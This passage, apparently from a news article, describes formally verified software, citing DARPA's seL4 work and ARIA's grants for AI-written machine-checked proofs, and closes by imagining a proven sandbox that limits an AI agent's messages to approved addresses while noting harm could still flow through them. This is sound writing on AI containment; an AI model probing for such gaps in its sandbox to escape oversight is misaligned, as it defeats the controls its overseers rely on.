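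Software of this kind has a precedent in an earlier program run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Formally verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a manned helicopter. Ammann cites this as proof that the approach can work, but adds that the effort needed to write proofs has grown too quickly as systems get larger. ARIA hopes AI can change that. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* offers further grants for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and expert attackers will also test that software.

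A proof could establish that a sandbox lets an agent's messages reach only approved addresses, regardless of the model's size or behavior. Somebody would still have to choose those addresses, and the proof would not cover harm done through them.
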